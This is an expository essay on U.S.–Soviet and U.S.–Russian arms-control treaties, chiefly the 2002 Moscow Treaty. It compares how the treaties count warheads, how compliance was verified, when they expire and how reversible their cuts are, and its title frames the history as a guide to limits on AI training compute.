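# Reversible, unverified and time-limited arms-control agreements, and what they suggest for limits on AI training compute

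## How arms-control treaties count weapons and check compliance

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. The best-known agreements are the nuclear treaties that the United States concluded with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, from 1972 onwards. Their requirements differ widely. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, both sides destroyed a whole class of missiles while inspectors from the other side watched, and the ban had no end date. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 let each side store the warheads it withdrew, gave neither any new right to inspect the other, and was to lapse on the day its limit took effect. Some researchers have proposed an international limit on the computing power used to train artificial-intelligence models, and its drafters would face the same choices.

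### Warheads, delivery vehicles and storage

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. The missile or bomber that carries it is its delivery vehicle. Strategic forces are the long-range weapons that the two countries can use to strike each other's homeland. Their delivery vehicles are land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. A missile sits in a launcher, which may be a concrete silo, a truck or a tube in a submarine. Many missiles carry several warheads and can send them to different targets. Each of these warheads sits inside its own reentry vehicle, a cone that protects it from heat on the way down.

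A deployed warhead is on a missile or at a bomber base, ready for use. A non-deployed warhead is intact but in storage. Moving a warhead from a missile to storage therefore lowers the deployed total without shrinking the stockpile. Putting it back on a missile or bomber with room for it is called uploading. Dismantlement means taking the warhead apart or destroying it, so that its owner cannot simply return it to service.

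The two totals can lie far apart. The United States and Russia each hold more than 5,000 warheads, according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, while the last treaty between them allowed each to deploy 1,550. (The larger figure also takes in short-range weapons and retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, so not all of the difference could go back on long-range missiles.)

### The strategic treaties, 1972 to 2026

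Washington and Moscow signed six agreements limiting strategic offensive forces, and four of them entered into force. The Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), signed on 26 May 1972, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have capped each side at 2,400 delivery vehicles and later 2,250, but never took effect. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed on 31 July 1991 and in force from December 1994 to December 2009, set limits of 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. START II, signed in 1993, would have reduced warheads to 3,500, but Russia repudiated it in June 2002, before it entered into force. The Moscow Treaty, signed on 24 May 2002, set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads for the end of 2012. New START, signed in 2010, replaced it on 5 February 2011 with limits of 1,550 deployed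 warheads, 700 deployed delivery vehicles, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. New START ended on 5 February 2026, after one five-year extension, and has no successor. Kang reported that when the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement.

The figures 6,000, 2,200 and 1,550 do not quite form a single downward trend, because the negotiators changed the counting method each time.

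### Counting rules

Negotiators limited launchers first because satellites could see them. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine in port, but it cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research in the years before 1972 into agreements that each side could check without entering the other's territory. A freeze on launchers met that requirement.

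It also left a large gap, because the negotiators placed no restriction on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which the United States had already tested by the time the talks opened in late 1969. Warhead numbers kept growing under the launcher limits. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* judges that this growth seriously undercut the value of both SALT agreements.

START I closed much of the gap with a counting rule that attributed an agreed number of warheads to each type of delivery vehicle. The parties recorded these numbers in a shared document and multiplied them by the number of vehicles deployed. If one side deployed 100 missiles of a type with three attributed warheads, they counted as 300 warheads, even if some carried only one or two. To prevent a side from secretly loading a fourth, the treaty also forbade deploying or flight-testing a missile with more than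 its attributed number.

For a new type of missile, the attributed number was the largest number of reentry vehicles its owner had flight-tested it with, including dummy releases. The other side could follow those tests from outside because each party had to broadcast its test missiles' telemetry, the measurements a missile radios down in flight. Each party could encrypt or otherwise withhold telemetry on no more than eleven flights a year.

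The counting rules were more lenient for bombers. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* attributes ten warheads to each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, but permits each to carry as many as 20. A full fleet of 150 would therefore have counted as 1,500 warheads while being allowed to carry 3,000. Soviet bombers had a similar discount, with each counted as eight warheads but allowed to carry up to 16.

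New START dropped attribution for missiles. Article III, as given in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, counts the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, so a missile that can carry three but carries only one counts as one warhead. The count for bombers became even less accurate than before, because each bomber counts as one warhead however many it can carry.

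The Moscow Treaty contained no counting rule, and the United States supplied its own definition. According to the papers that the White House sent to the Senate, published as the U.S. Senate's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002), the United States counted warheads on missiles in their launchers and weapons loaded on bombers or stored at bomber bases, minus a small number of spares. An American bomber with a full load of 20 cruise missiles stored at its base would have counted as ten warheads under START I, 20 under the American reading of the Moscow Treaty and one under New START.

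### Inspections, data and satellites

Verification is the set of agreed measures that parties use to check each other's compliance. It usually starts with a declaration. Under START I, each side listed its missiles, launchers and bombers in a common database. Each then notified the other of changes, movements and eliminations through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had to acknowledge each message within an hour. Inspectors visited bases to see whether the equipment there matched the list. They could not visit every base, but they did not need to, because a government that falsified its list could not know which entry they would check.

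START I inspectors had several jobs. Some confirmed the opening inventory or later updates to it. Some visited suspect sites to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles, and others stayed permanently at the factories that made such missiles and counted what came out. Reentry-vehicle inspections confirmed that a missile held no more warheads than the number attributed to it. If it held fewer, the inspections might not have shown how many, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, a briefing for members of the US Congress. That did not matter for START I, which used the attributed number, but it would matter for any later treaty that limited actual warheads, so New START's inspection rights covered the number of warheads on deployed missiles. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year under New START, according to Outlook India's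 *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

Each government also watches from outside with its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which treaties call national technical means. States would do this without an agreement, but a treaty can add a promise not to interfere with the other side's sensors or conceal treaty-limited weapons from them, and sometimes active help. Under START I, each party could make seven requests a year for a display in the open. For truck-mounted missiles, for example, the other side had to open the shelter roofs and bring the launchers out or halfway out within 12 hours of the request. The launchers had to stay visible until 18 hours after the request.

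Satellites can detect large objects such as silos and submarines, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty while promising to respect the numerical limits. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, American officials detected no breakout, meaning a rapid move past the limits. But for three years running they reported that, without inspections, they could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit.

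### Reversible, verified, expiring

The table compares six agreements on reversibility, verification and duration, three properties that are easily confused. Reversibility is how quickly and cheaply a party can return to the forces it gave up. Duration depends on whether the text contains a sunset clause, a provision that ends the treaty or one of its limits on a set date unless the parties extend it. Four of the agreements belong to the strategic series. The other two are the INF Treaty, which covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the Biological Weapons Convention, a ban that now has 189 member states.

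| Agreement | How reversible are the cuts? | How do parties check? | When does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Very: a freeze on missile launchers, with no limit on warheads | National technical means only | After five years |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Less so: members destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes | No inspections; consultation, and complaints to the UN Security Council | Never (unlimited duration) |
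| INF Treaty (1987) | Hardly, for missiles and launchers; owners could keep the warhead devices | On-site inspections, most of them for 13 years only; data exchange; national technical means | Never (unlimited duration) |
| START I (1991) | Partly: parties destroy or convert surplus launchers and bombers but keep warheads | On-site inspections, data exchange, national technical means | After 15 years, extendable five years at a time |
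| Moscow Treaty (2002) | Very: no duty to destroy anything | Nothing of its own; START I's system until December 2009 | 31 December 2012, extendable |
| New START (2010) | Largely: parties destroy or convert surplus launchers and bombers but keep warheads and spare room on missiles | On-site inspections, data exchange, national technical means | After ten years, extendable by up to five |

Most of these entries are matters of degree, especially reversibility. The INF Treaty comes closest to a permanent cut. The two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. For the American Pershing II, crews burned or blew up the rocket stages, crushed the front section and sawed the launcher chassis in two at a point that was not an assembly joint. But the elimination protocol, in the treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987), allowed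 the owner to remove the nuclear device and the guidance elements before the missile reached the elimination site, so the nuclear device, the most expensive part to replace, could survive.

The Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* notes that no strategic treaty before 2002 required anyone to destroy a warhead either (SORT is another name for the Moscow Treaty). The earlier treaties made reductions harder to reverse by restricting delivery vehicles, since a stored warhead poses little immediate threat without one. START I also had a rule for missiles that stayed in service with fewer warheads. If a party lowered the number of warheads attributed to each missile of a type by more than two, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one. New START has no such rule, which is one reason to call its cuts more reversible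 than START I's, even though both treaties limited launchers.

Biological weapons are harder to place on this scale. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists a duty to destroy weapons or turn them to peaceful purposes. But a state can grow a new stock of a pathogen far more easily than it can build a new missile force, so destroying a stock achieves less than it does with other weapons.

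Verification also varies in degree. SALT I relied on satellites, which were adequate for counting silos. The Moscow Treaty, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2002), provides for a commission that meets twice a year but contains no inspection or data-exchange clause. Its parties relied on START I, which expired three years before the Moscow limit was due to take effect. Even treaties of unlimited duration have allowed withdrawal. The Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty both let a party withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019.

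Reversibility, verification and duration vary independently, or nearly so, across treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty both required destruction and had unlimited terms, but only the INF Treaty provided for inspections. New START and the Moscow Treaty both expired and left warheads in storage, but only New START provided for inspections. START I had an end date too, but it required launchers to be destroyed. Inspections can also end before the obligation they verify. The right to inspect bases under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, after 13 years, while the ban itself continued.

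None of the six agreements in the table sets an easily reversible limit with no end date. Such an agreement is possible, and six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the gap fits the way governments bargain. A state that insists on keeping its withdrawn weapons intact usually wants the option of using them again, and that gives it a reason to want an end date too.

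## The Moscow Treaty of 2002

Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002, less than five months after talks began. It has five articles and fewer than 500 words, while START I, as the Arms Control Association pointed out, ran to several hundred pages. The two governments could not agree on one name, so the English title refers to "strategic offensive reductions" and the Russian one to the reduction of strategic offensive "potentials". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Americans reportedly kept out the word "arms" because it would have implied that the parties had to eliminate some weapons.

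### The text, article by article

The treaty's only limit, in Article I, required each party to reduce its strategic nuclear warheads to no more than "1700-2200" by 31 December 2012. Although the limit was written as a range, only the upper figure mattered in practice, since a party with 2,200 warheads on that day would have complied. The numbers came from the Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon study completed in late 2001, which put American needs within that range.

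The article does not define a strategic nuclear warhead, but refers to three statements that the presidents had made in late 2001. On 13 November Bush promised to cut "operationally deployed" warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, and Putin proposed cutting strategic arms by at least a factor of three. On 13 December Putin gave a range of 1,500 to 2,200 and called for reductions that were irreversible and verifiable, though the treaty provides for neither. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings, published as *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002), Secretary of State Colin Powell testified that American negotiators had proposed a detailed definition but Russia had not agreed to it, so each party could define the term in its own way. The United States published its definition, but the Arms Control Association notes that Russia never said publicly which warheads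 it considered limited.

Article I also lets each party decide the composition and structure of its forces, with none of the restrictions on particular types of missile found in earlier treaties. START I required the Soviet Union to eliminate half of its 308 heavy ICBMs, and START II would have banned all land-based missiles with more than one warhead. American governments had long wanted that ban because one or two attacking warheads can destroy a missile that carries ten, so its owner may feel pressure to launch first in a crisis.

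The limit took effect only on the last day of 2012. A party could have deployed 3,000 warheads in 2005, 2,000 in 2008 and 3,500 in 2011 without a breach, as long as it was back at 2,200 on that day. START I's separate ceiling of 6,000 applied until December 2009, but the Moscow Treaty set no interim limits. Senators asked whether the words "reduce and limit" in Article I ruled out increases along the way. Powell answered in writing that they did not, and that American negotiators had made this clear to the Russians. The word "limit" would matter only if the parties extended the treaty. Otherwise the ceiling would have bound them for a single day, because the treaty expired on the same date.

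Article II is a single sentence in which the parties agree that START remains in force in accordance with its terms. Senator Joseph Biden, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said this appeared only to acknowledge the obvious. Powell replied that it kept the two treaties separate, so that START's provisions did not extend to the new one. In a political declaration signed the same day, the presidents said that START's inspections and data exchanges would provide the foundation for confidence in the new cuts. The wording of Article II also implied that START II had been abandoned, since, as the Congressional Research Service observes, it refers to "START" without a number, as though there were only one such treaty.

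Article III creates the twice-yearly Bilateral Implementation Commission but gives it no agenda, procedures or powers.

Article IV covers ratification, expiry and withdrawal. The treaty was to last until 31 December 2012 unless the parties extended it or replaced it sooner. Either party could withdraw on three months' written notice "in exercising its national sovereignty". START I had required six months' notice and the usual declaration that the party's supreme interests were in jeopardy. Senators noticed that a party could give notice on 30 September 2012 and escape the treaty's only obligation without giving a reason. Powell called this implausible because both sides would have begun their reductions long before. He was probably right, but he was predicting what the two governments would want, and the treaty did not prevent either from leaving this way. Article V provides for the treaty's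 registration with the United Nations.

### From a handshake to a treaty

Bush came into office in 2001 wanting fewer nuclear weapons and no new treaty about them. When Putin visited Washington that November, Bush announced that the United States would cut its weapons unilaterally and said the two countries did not need endless hours of arms-control talks. He offered to write the pledge on a piece of paper but thought a handshake would be good enough. Unilateral cuts were attractive because the United States could change the size and make-up of its forces if new threats appeared. In his letter to the Senate, included in the U.S. Senate papers on the treaty, Bush described reciprocal cuts as preferable but said the United States had been prepared to go ahead alone.

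Russia, by contrast, wanted a binding treaty, and first proposed a limit of 1,500 warheads. Its forces were going to shrink in any case, because old missiles were reaching the end of their lives and the country could not afford to replace them all. It had planned to build up to 30 new SS-27 missiles a year but was building fewer than ten. To keep as many warheads as START II would have allowed, it would have needed more than 800 ICBMs, which most analysts thought beyond its means. A binding treaty would require the United States to reduce its forces too, even after Bush left office. It would also show Putin's critics at home that Washington still treated Russia as an equal, at least in arms control.

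The American government was divided over whether the agreement should be binding. Pentagon officials argued against any binding limit on offensive weapons. Douglas Feith, an undersecretary of defense, told a Senate committee in February 2002 that there was no reason to dictate Russia's forces by legal means and that it would be imprudent to fix America's own. Some officials would have accepted binding rules only on how to verify the number of deployed warheads. Powell wanted a binding agreement because it would help Putin, whom many Russians criticised for backing the American war on terrorism and accepting American troops at bases on former Soviet territory. In February he told senators that the agreement would be legally binding. Bush endorsed this in March, saying there had to be a document that would outlive both presidents.

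The agreement's legal form was still undecided. The administration could have submitted it as an executive agreement, which would have needed a simple majority in both houses of Congress, or as a treaty, which needed two-thirds of the Senate. In mid-March Biden and Jesse Helms, the committee's senior Republican, wrote to the White House that an agreement with significant obligations on deployed warheads would constitute a treaty. Bush announced a treaty on 13 May, and an administration official acknowledged that the senators' letter had contributed to the change. Biden later recalled that when they next met, Bush told him he had got his treaty and now owed Bush in return.

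### Counting rules and stored warheads

The Pentagon cared less about the form of the agreement once it became clear how little the agreement would contain. Russia had proposed counting rules like START I's. Rose Gottemoeller, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reported in May 2002 that Moscow wanted to go further and count every delivery vehicle as carrying the maximum number of warheads it could hold. A party could then have lowered its total only by destroying missiles, submarines or bombers, and it would have had no delivery vehicles on which to remount any warheads it kept in storage.

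The Congressional Research Service calculated that under such rules the United States would have kept nearly 4,000 countable warheads even if it deployed no more than 2,200. The difference came from counting warheads that submarines and bombers could carry but did not. The Navy was converting four Trident submarines to carry conventional weapons and did not want to remove their launch tubes. With 24 tubes per submarine and eight warheads per missile, those four would have counted as 768 warheads. Two more submarines would be in overhaul at any given time, which could add another 384. The Air Force assigned many of its heavy bombers to conventional units from day to day but wanted to keep them able to carry nuclear weapons, and the Russian proposal would have counted each at its full load. To get below 2,200 by Russia's method, the United States would have had to scrap or rebuild submarines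 and bombers that it wanted for conventional war. Powell estimated that replacing weapons-dispensing equipment on the bombers alone would probably cost billions of dollars.

After the Nuclear Posture Review indicated that the United States would store the warheads it removed, Russia also called for both sides to destroy their removed warheads. The Americans replied that no earlier treaty had required this. By mid-March Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had conceded that the warheads could stay in storage for a time.

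It is unclear how much Moscow wanted warheads destroyed. Powell told the Senate that Russian officials had called for warhead destruction in public but never proposed it in the negotiations, where they asked for the elimination of launchers. Mizin, a researcher at a non-proliferation institute, writes in *The Treaty of Moscow* that the Russian General Staff expected Washington to refuse and be embarrassed, and would have loathed giving Americans access to Russian storage sites had Washington agreed. Mizin cites no source for this, and Powell had a reason to play the demand down. But the two accounts are consistent, and they suggest that Russia was more serious about the counting rule, which Washington also refused.

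Some American proposals were looser than the final text. According to press reports, the United States asked for the right to withdraw on 45 days' notice, and to exceed the limit temporarily without withdrawing if "international geostrategic circumstances" warranted it. The parties compromised on three months' notice. The second proposal became unnecessary once the draft contained no interim limits, because either side could already exceed 2,200 warheads at any time before the final day.

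Both governments said at first that they wanted new verification measures. American officials suggested more detailed data exchanges, visits to particular sites and additional kinds of inspection, and in March Bush called verification the most important thing. Russia apparently wanted a formal system with fixed inspection rights, while the United States preferred less specific cooperation. They put off the question until after the signing and did not return to it until 2006. Moscow also failed to get a written assurance that American missile defences would not undermine its deterrent. In their declaration, the presidents instead promised transparency and cooperation on missile defence.

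Russia accepted the American position on counting in early May, and the two sides settled the remaining terms within days. Russia got a legally binding treaty, but the United States got nearly everything it wanted in the text. Mizin describes the exchange as a political gambit in which Putin accepted a weak treaty in return for recognition as an important, if junior, partner. Some Russian officials hoped to regain later what they had conceded. General Yuri Baluyevsky of the General Staff suggested that the new commission could discuss what to do with stored warheads, but those discussions never took place.

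### Ratification and the critics

Powell asked the Senate for a one-sentence resolution and nearly got it. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty 19 to 0 in February 2003, with two binding conditions, both requiring annual reports. On 6 March the full Senate rejected two amendments. One would have required the intelligence agencies to report each year on how well they could monitor Russian compliance, and it failed 45 to 50. The other would have required the president to consult Congress 60 days before withdrawing from the treaty or extending it, and it failed 44 to 50. The Senate then approved the treaty 95 to 0. Republicans liked its lack of restrictions, and Democrats were glad that the administration had signed an arms-control treaty at all.

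The Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, postponed its vote in March because of the American decision to invade Iraq. It approved the treaty on 14 May by 294 to 134. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)*, the ratification law reportedly said that Russia should consider withdrawing if other states significantly built up their strategic forces or if a missile defence could significantly weaken Russia's arsenal. Russia had been unable to get its concern about missile defence into the treaty itself. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 2003.

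There was a good deal of unease about the treaty despite the near-unanimous Senate vote. In *The 2002 Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions*, Goldblat (2002), an arms-control scholar in Geneva, called the agreement "remarkable for what it allows rather than for what it prohibits". Goldblat pointed out that both countries could go on building warheads, missiles and bombers without restriction and could even enlarge their arsenals, but acknowledged that having fewer weapons ready for instant launch might make an accidental war less likely. The American analyst Joseph Cirincione stated the main complaint in the title of a July 2002 article, *The Moscow Treaty Will Not Eliminate Weapons or Reduce Arsenals*.

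The administration did not dispute the facts. Powell told Biden that the treaty would allow the United States to have "as many warheads as you want", and estimated that the country would keep about 4,600, deployed and reserve weapons combined. He defended the reserve on the ground that the United States, unlike Russia, could not make new warheads and needed spares in case a type proved faulty. He added that storage cost money, so the Pentagon would have every incentive to get rid of warheads it did not need. He also thought the concept of irreversibility was flawed, because any reduction can be reversed with enough time and money. That is true, but it does not answer the critics, who were worried about how much time and money a reversal would take. Biden raised this concern at the hearing when he noted that this time the launchers could survive along with the warheads.

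Senator John Kerry also questioned the treaty's rationale. If Russia was now a friend, he argued, it was hard to see which enemy required 1,700 deployed warheads. If the United States was keeping them as a hedge against Russia, it should want verification and destruction. Powell answered that Russia would still have thousands of weapons for years, that other countries might acquire them, and that the Pentagon had arrived at this range after months of study. His answer explained the number but did not resolve the dilemma. The administration was relying on Russian friendship to justify the lack of checks and on uncertainty about the future to justify the reserve. These positions are compatible, since a good relationship can deteriorate, but a government that takes that risk seriously has some reason to want better information about the other side's forces.

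Other critics worried about theft. The Carnegie Endowment's *SORT of a Treaty* (2003) called the cuts a useful step but warned that they might make the theft or sale of Russian weapons more likely, because neither the treaty nor later talks covered the security of the warheads Russia deactivated. Kerry called the absence of any accounting for these warheads the treaty's most gaping hole. Powell replied that a separate American programme already paid to secure and dismantle Russian weapons, with roughly $1 billion a year going to Russia for work on all kinds of weapons of mass destruction. Senator Richard Lugar, one of the programme's founders, supported the treaty but complained that Congress's certification rules had blocked new projects.

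Some experts in Moscow also objected, saying it was better to have "no treaty than a bad one", according to Mizin. The same terms would affect the two sides differently. The United States could afford to maintain its surplus warheads and the missiles and bombers to carry them. Russia lacked the funds and storage sites to do the same and would have to scrap its ageing systems. On this view, the right to reverse the cuts was worth much more to the richer party.

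The expiry date drew criticism too, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2025) still lists it among the treaty's weaknesses. Biden asked how binding a limit could be if it lapsed on the day it took effect. Powell answered that neither side could rebuild its forces overnight and that the parties might well find it useful to extend the treaty. The treaty also had no milestones. Powell said the administration had not wanted any because it did not want to have to meet one every year.

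### Implementation, 2003 to 2011

The United States began by retiring all 50 of its ten-warhead Peacekeeper missiles and taking four Trident submarines out of nuclear service, which Powell estimated would remove about 1,100 deployed warheads by 2007. On 9 February 2009 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, reported that the country had reduced its deployed warheads to 2,200. The State Department put the figure at 2,126 by the middle of that year, more than three years ahead of the deadline.

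The United States also reduced the part of its arsenal that the treaty did not limit. In 2004 it announced a plan to cut its total stockpile of roughly 10,000 warheads, deployed and stored, almost in half by 2012. It met that goal by 2007 and promised a further 15 percent cut, the Arms Control Association reports. As Powell had predicted, the government did not keep everything it was allowed to.

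Russia's performance is harder to judge. It never declared how many warheads it had under the treaty. Outside experts put its deployed force at close to 2,600 in January 2010, which was not a breach because Russia still had almost three years to meet the limit. But without a definition, nobody outside the Russian government could have said exactly what total it had to reach. In talks in early 2004, American officials had already expressed concern about how Russia intended to count its reductions.

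The commission might have resolved this, but the Congressional Research Service says that it rarely met, partly because a treaty with so few rules gave the parties little to discuss. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists two meetings each in 2004, 2006 and 2007. The treaty required two a year, which would have meant about 15 over nearly eight years instead of six. At the later meetings, the two sides exchanged confidential briefings on their forces. A separate working group on transparency in offensive weapons met four times, the last in January 2005, before the two governments disbanded it.

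By then, Russia wanted a detailed replacement for START I, with the definitions that the Moscow Treaty lacked. The Bush administration preferred to keep only some of START's monitoring. Barack Obama's administration agreed to negotiate a full treaty, New START, which superseded the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, almost 23 months before it was due to expire. The deadline for meeting the Moscow Treaty's one numerical limit therefore never arrived, so the treaty never required either party to hold its warheads below a particular number.

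### Compliance with cuts already planned

The treaty's record is weak evidence that it changed what either country did, even though the United States met its target early and Russia had broken no rule when the treaty ended. Powell told the Senate that the United States was going to make these cuts anyway, and that Bush would have gone ahead even if Russia had chosen to stay at 6,000 warheads. The United States reached 2,200 warheads three years early, which fits that account, since a government that cuts only because a treaty obliges it to has little reason to finish ahead of time.

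Russia's case is similar, though less certain. The Congressional Research Service projected two possible Russian forces for the end of the treaty's term. If Russia built 30 new missiles a year with three warheads each, it would have 2,064 warheads, and if it built ten a year with one warhead each, it would have 1,624. Both totals are below the treaty's upper limit of 2,200. The actual decline was slower than in either projection, and on the 2010 estimate Russia still had about 400 warheads to remove. The limit might therefore have begun to constrain Russia in 2011 or 2012, but New START replaced it first.

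The treaty would have faced a real test only if a party had wanted more than 2,200 warheads and held back because of it, and neither party did. Relations worsened, particularly over American plans to put missile interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, but neither side withdrew, though the treaty made that easy, and the cuts continued. The treaty may have helped to keep things stable, but the simpler explanation is that both governments still had their original reasons for cutting.

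The best argument that a binding document added something comes from 1991 and 1992, when the American, Soviet and Russian presidents made parallel, non-binding pledges to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons. Thousands soon came out of service, but a decade later Washington was still unsure whether Russia had finished. Biden assumed that Bush had agreed to a treaty in 2002 partly to avoid another such quarrel. But the Moscow Treaty had no agreed definition and no count, so it could have led to the same quarrel in 2012. Its legal form was also supposed to hold later presidents to the limit, but this also went untested on the American side because Obama wanted a lower limit and negotiated one.

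## Cuts that can be reversed

The United States met the Moscow Treaty's target partly by taking warheads off missiles that it kept in service, so it could have put many of those warheads back. Cuts vary widely in how long they take to undo, from days to a decade, and in how soon other countries would notice the reversal.

### A scale of reversibility

Researchers treat reversibility as a scale because no disarmament step is final. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the London research group VERTIC, ranked steps by the cost and difficulty of undoing them. In 2018 an international partnership on disarmament verification added the time a reversal would take and the likelihood of detecting it, as Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein recount in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (2025). These two factors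 need to be considered together, because a rival can respond only in the time left after it discovers the reversal. If rebuilding takes two years and the rival discovers it after 18 months, it has six months to respond.

The table orders seven steps roughly from the easiest to reverse to the hardest. Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible, and a pit is the core that a factory makes from it. The times for warheads and launchers draw on Cliff and colleagues and on the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026). Most of the times in the last three rows come from Mayhew and colleagues, who assumed that a state had given up all its nuclear weapons and wanted to have at least ten again.

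| Step | What going back requires | Rough time | Would others notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead removed from missile or bomber | Remounting it | Hours or days for a small force, many months for a large submarine fleet | Probably, if the work is on a large scale |
| Warhead moved to distant storage | Transporting and remounting it | Little longer | Yes, if inspectors monitor the store, which no nuclear treaty has arranged |
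| Launcher converted to another use | Undoing the conversion | From fairly quick to several years | Depends on the conversion and on access for inspectors |
| Launcher destroyed | Building a new one | Years | Usually, since silos and submarines are large |
| Warhead dismantled | Reassembling it, or making a new pit if the state destroyed the old one | For new pits, months to a year with a working factory and several years without | Not easily, if the numbers are small |
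| Fissile material disposed of | Producing or recovering more | At least two to five extra years | Probably, if the state has to build new plants |
| Production line closed | Restarting or rebuilding it | About five years after destruction of military plants, five to ten if civilian plants went too | Fairly easily, where no such plants are allowed |

The times in the first row range from hours to months because the forces differ in size. Cliff and colleagues imagined a state that had just taken its 129 warheads off its missiles and aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists considered the American submarine fleet, in which each boat has to return to port in turn.

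The order can also differ between countries, since a step has little effect if the state can do without what it gave up. Closing an enrichment plant hardly matters to a state with a large stock of enriched uranium, nor does losing a pit factory if it has plenty of spare pits. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium each. Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear materials whom Cliff and colleagues cite, calculated that both would still have had enough plutonium for thousands of weapons.

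Closing a plant is also a much weaker limit than destroying it. The measures at North Korea's Yongbyon complex in the 2000s were meant to delay a restart by only about a year.

Dismantling a warhead may take several weeks, but Bunn has proposed a faster way to disable one. Modern pits are hollow, with a thin tube through which tritium gas enters. A technician could push steel wire through the tube until it filled the hollow, and the surrounding explosives could then no longer compress the pit enough to set off a chain reaction. To repair the weapon, its owner would have to take it apart, cut the pit open and remanufacture the pit. Bunn estimated that a country could disable thousands of warheads this way within weeks, and that inspectors could confirm it from a gamma-ray image of one square inch of each pit. If this works as described, a country could quickly make a large cut that would be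 hard to reverse.

Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons remains after the hardware is gone. Ford, a former American arms-control official who is sceptical of the whole idea of irreversibility, argues in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024) that rebuilding would be vastly easier than building the first time, because everyone now knows it is possible. Even the first effort, the Manhattan Project, took only about four years. But some of the skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it on the job and cannot fully write it down. If a generation of machinists who shape weapon components retired without successors, later ones would have to rediscover the craft. Ritchie, in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), therefore describes irreversible disarmament as the unmaking of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. A treaty of ten or 15 years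 is too short for much of this skill to be lost, especially if both sides still maintain thousands of warheads.

### Where treaties fall on the scale

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required cuts that were hard to reverse. It named the battleships and battlecruisers that each of five navies could keep, and the American, British and Japanese navies had to dispose of the rest of theirs, including those under construction. They had six months to make the ships unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping them. A battleship took years to build, so no navy could quickly replace the ships it had scrapped. The treaty allowed some conversions, and the United States and Japan turned several unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers.

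The INF Treaty's destruction of missiles was comparable, but both countries kept the industries that could design new ones. Burning the rocket motors made a return to such missiles slow and expensive, but still possible. The treaty collapsed in 2019, and Mayhew and colleagues report that both countries now plan to deploy ground-launched missiles of the kind it banned.

START I required the parties to eliminate launchers, but it also let them reduce the number of warheads on missiles that stayed in service, a practice called downloading. Downloading costs less than building new missiles with fewer warheads, and a missile that carries one warhead is a less attractive target than one that carries ten. Because the owner can put the warheads back, the treaty let each side take credit for at most 1,250 downloaded warheads at a time, and for at most four on any missile.

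The negotiators applied this limit even where reversal looked difficult. The Soviet Union said it had reduced the SS-N-18, a submarine-launched missile, from seven warheads to three. It also said it had destroyed all the seven-warhead front sections and designed the new ones so that they could not carry more than three. Under the treaty, each deployed SS-N-18 still counted as a reduction of four warheads against the Soviet allowance.

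Converting weapons caused more trouble than destroying them. START I let the parties convert nuclear bombers to conventional roles if they made them visibly different from nuclear bombers and based them separately, away from nuclear storage sites. Russia worried that the United States could convert its bombers back to nuclear roles, though this would have taken time and effort. The two sides never fully settled the matter, but they carried out the treaty.

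Later agreements relied more on downloading. START II would have dropped the 1,250 ceiling on downloaded warheads, although it would also have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that a third START treaty should include measures on destroying warheads, partly to prevent "a rapid increase in the number of warheads". That treaty never came about, and Cliff and colleagues suggest that the Moscow Treaty was a step back in irreversibility.

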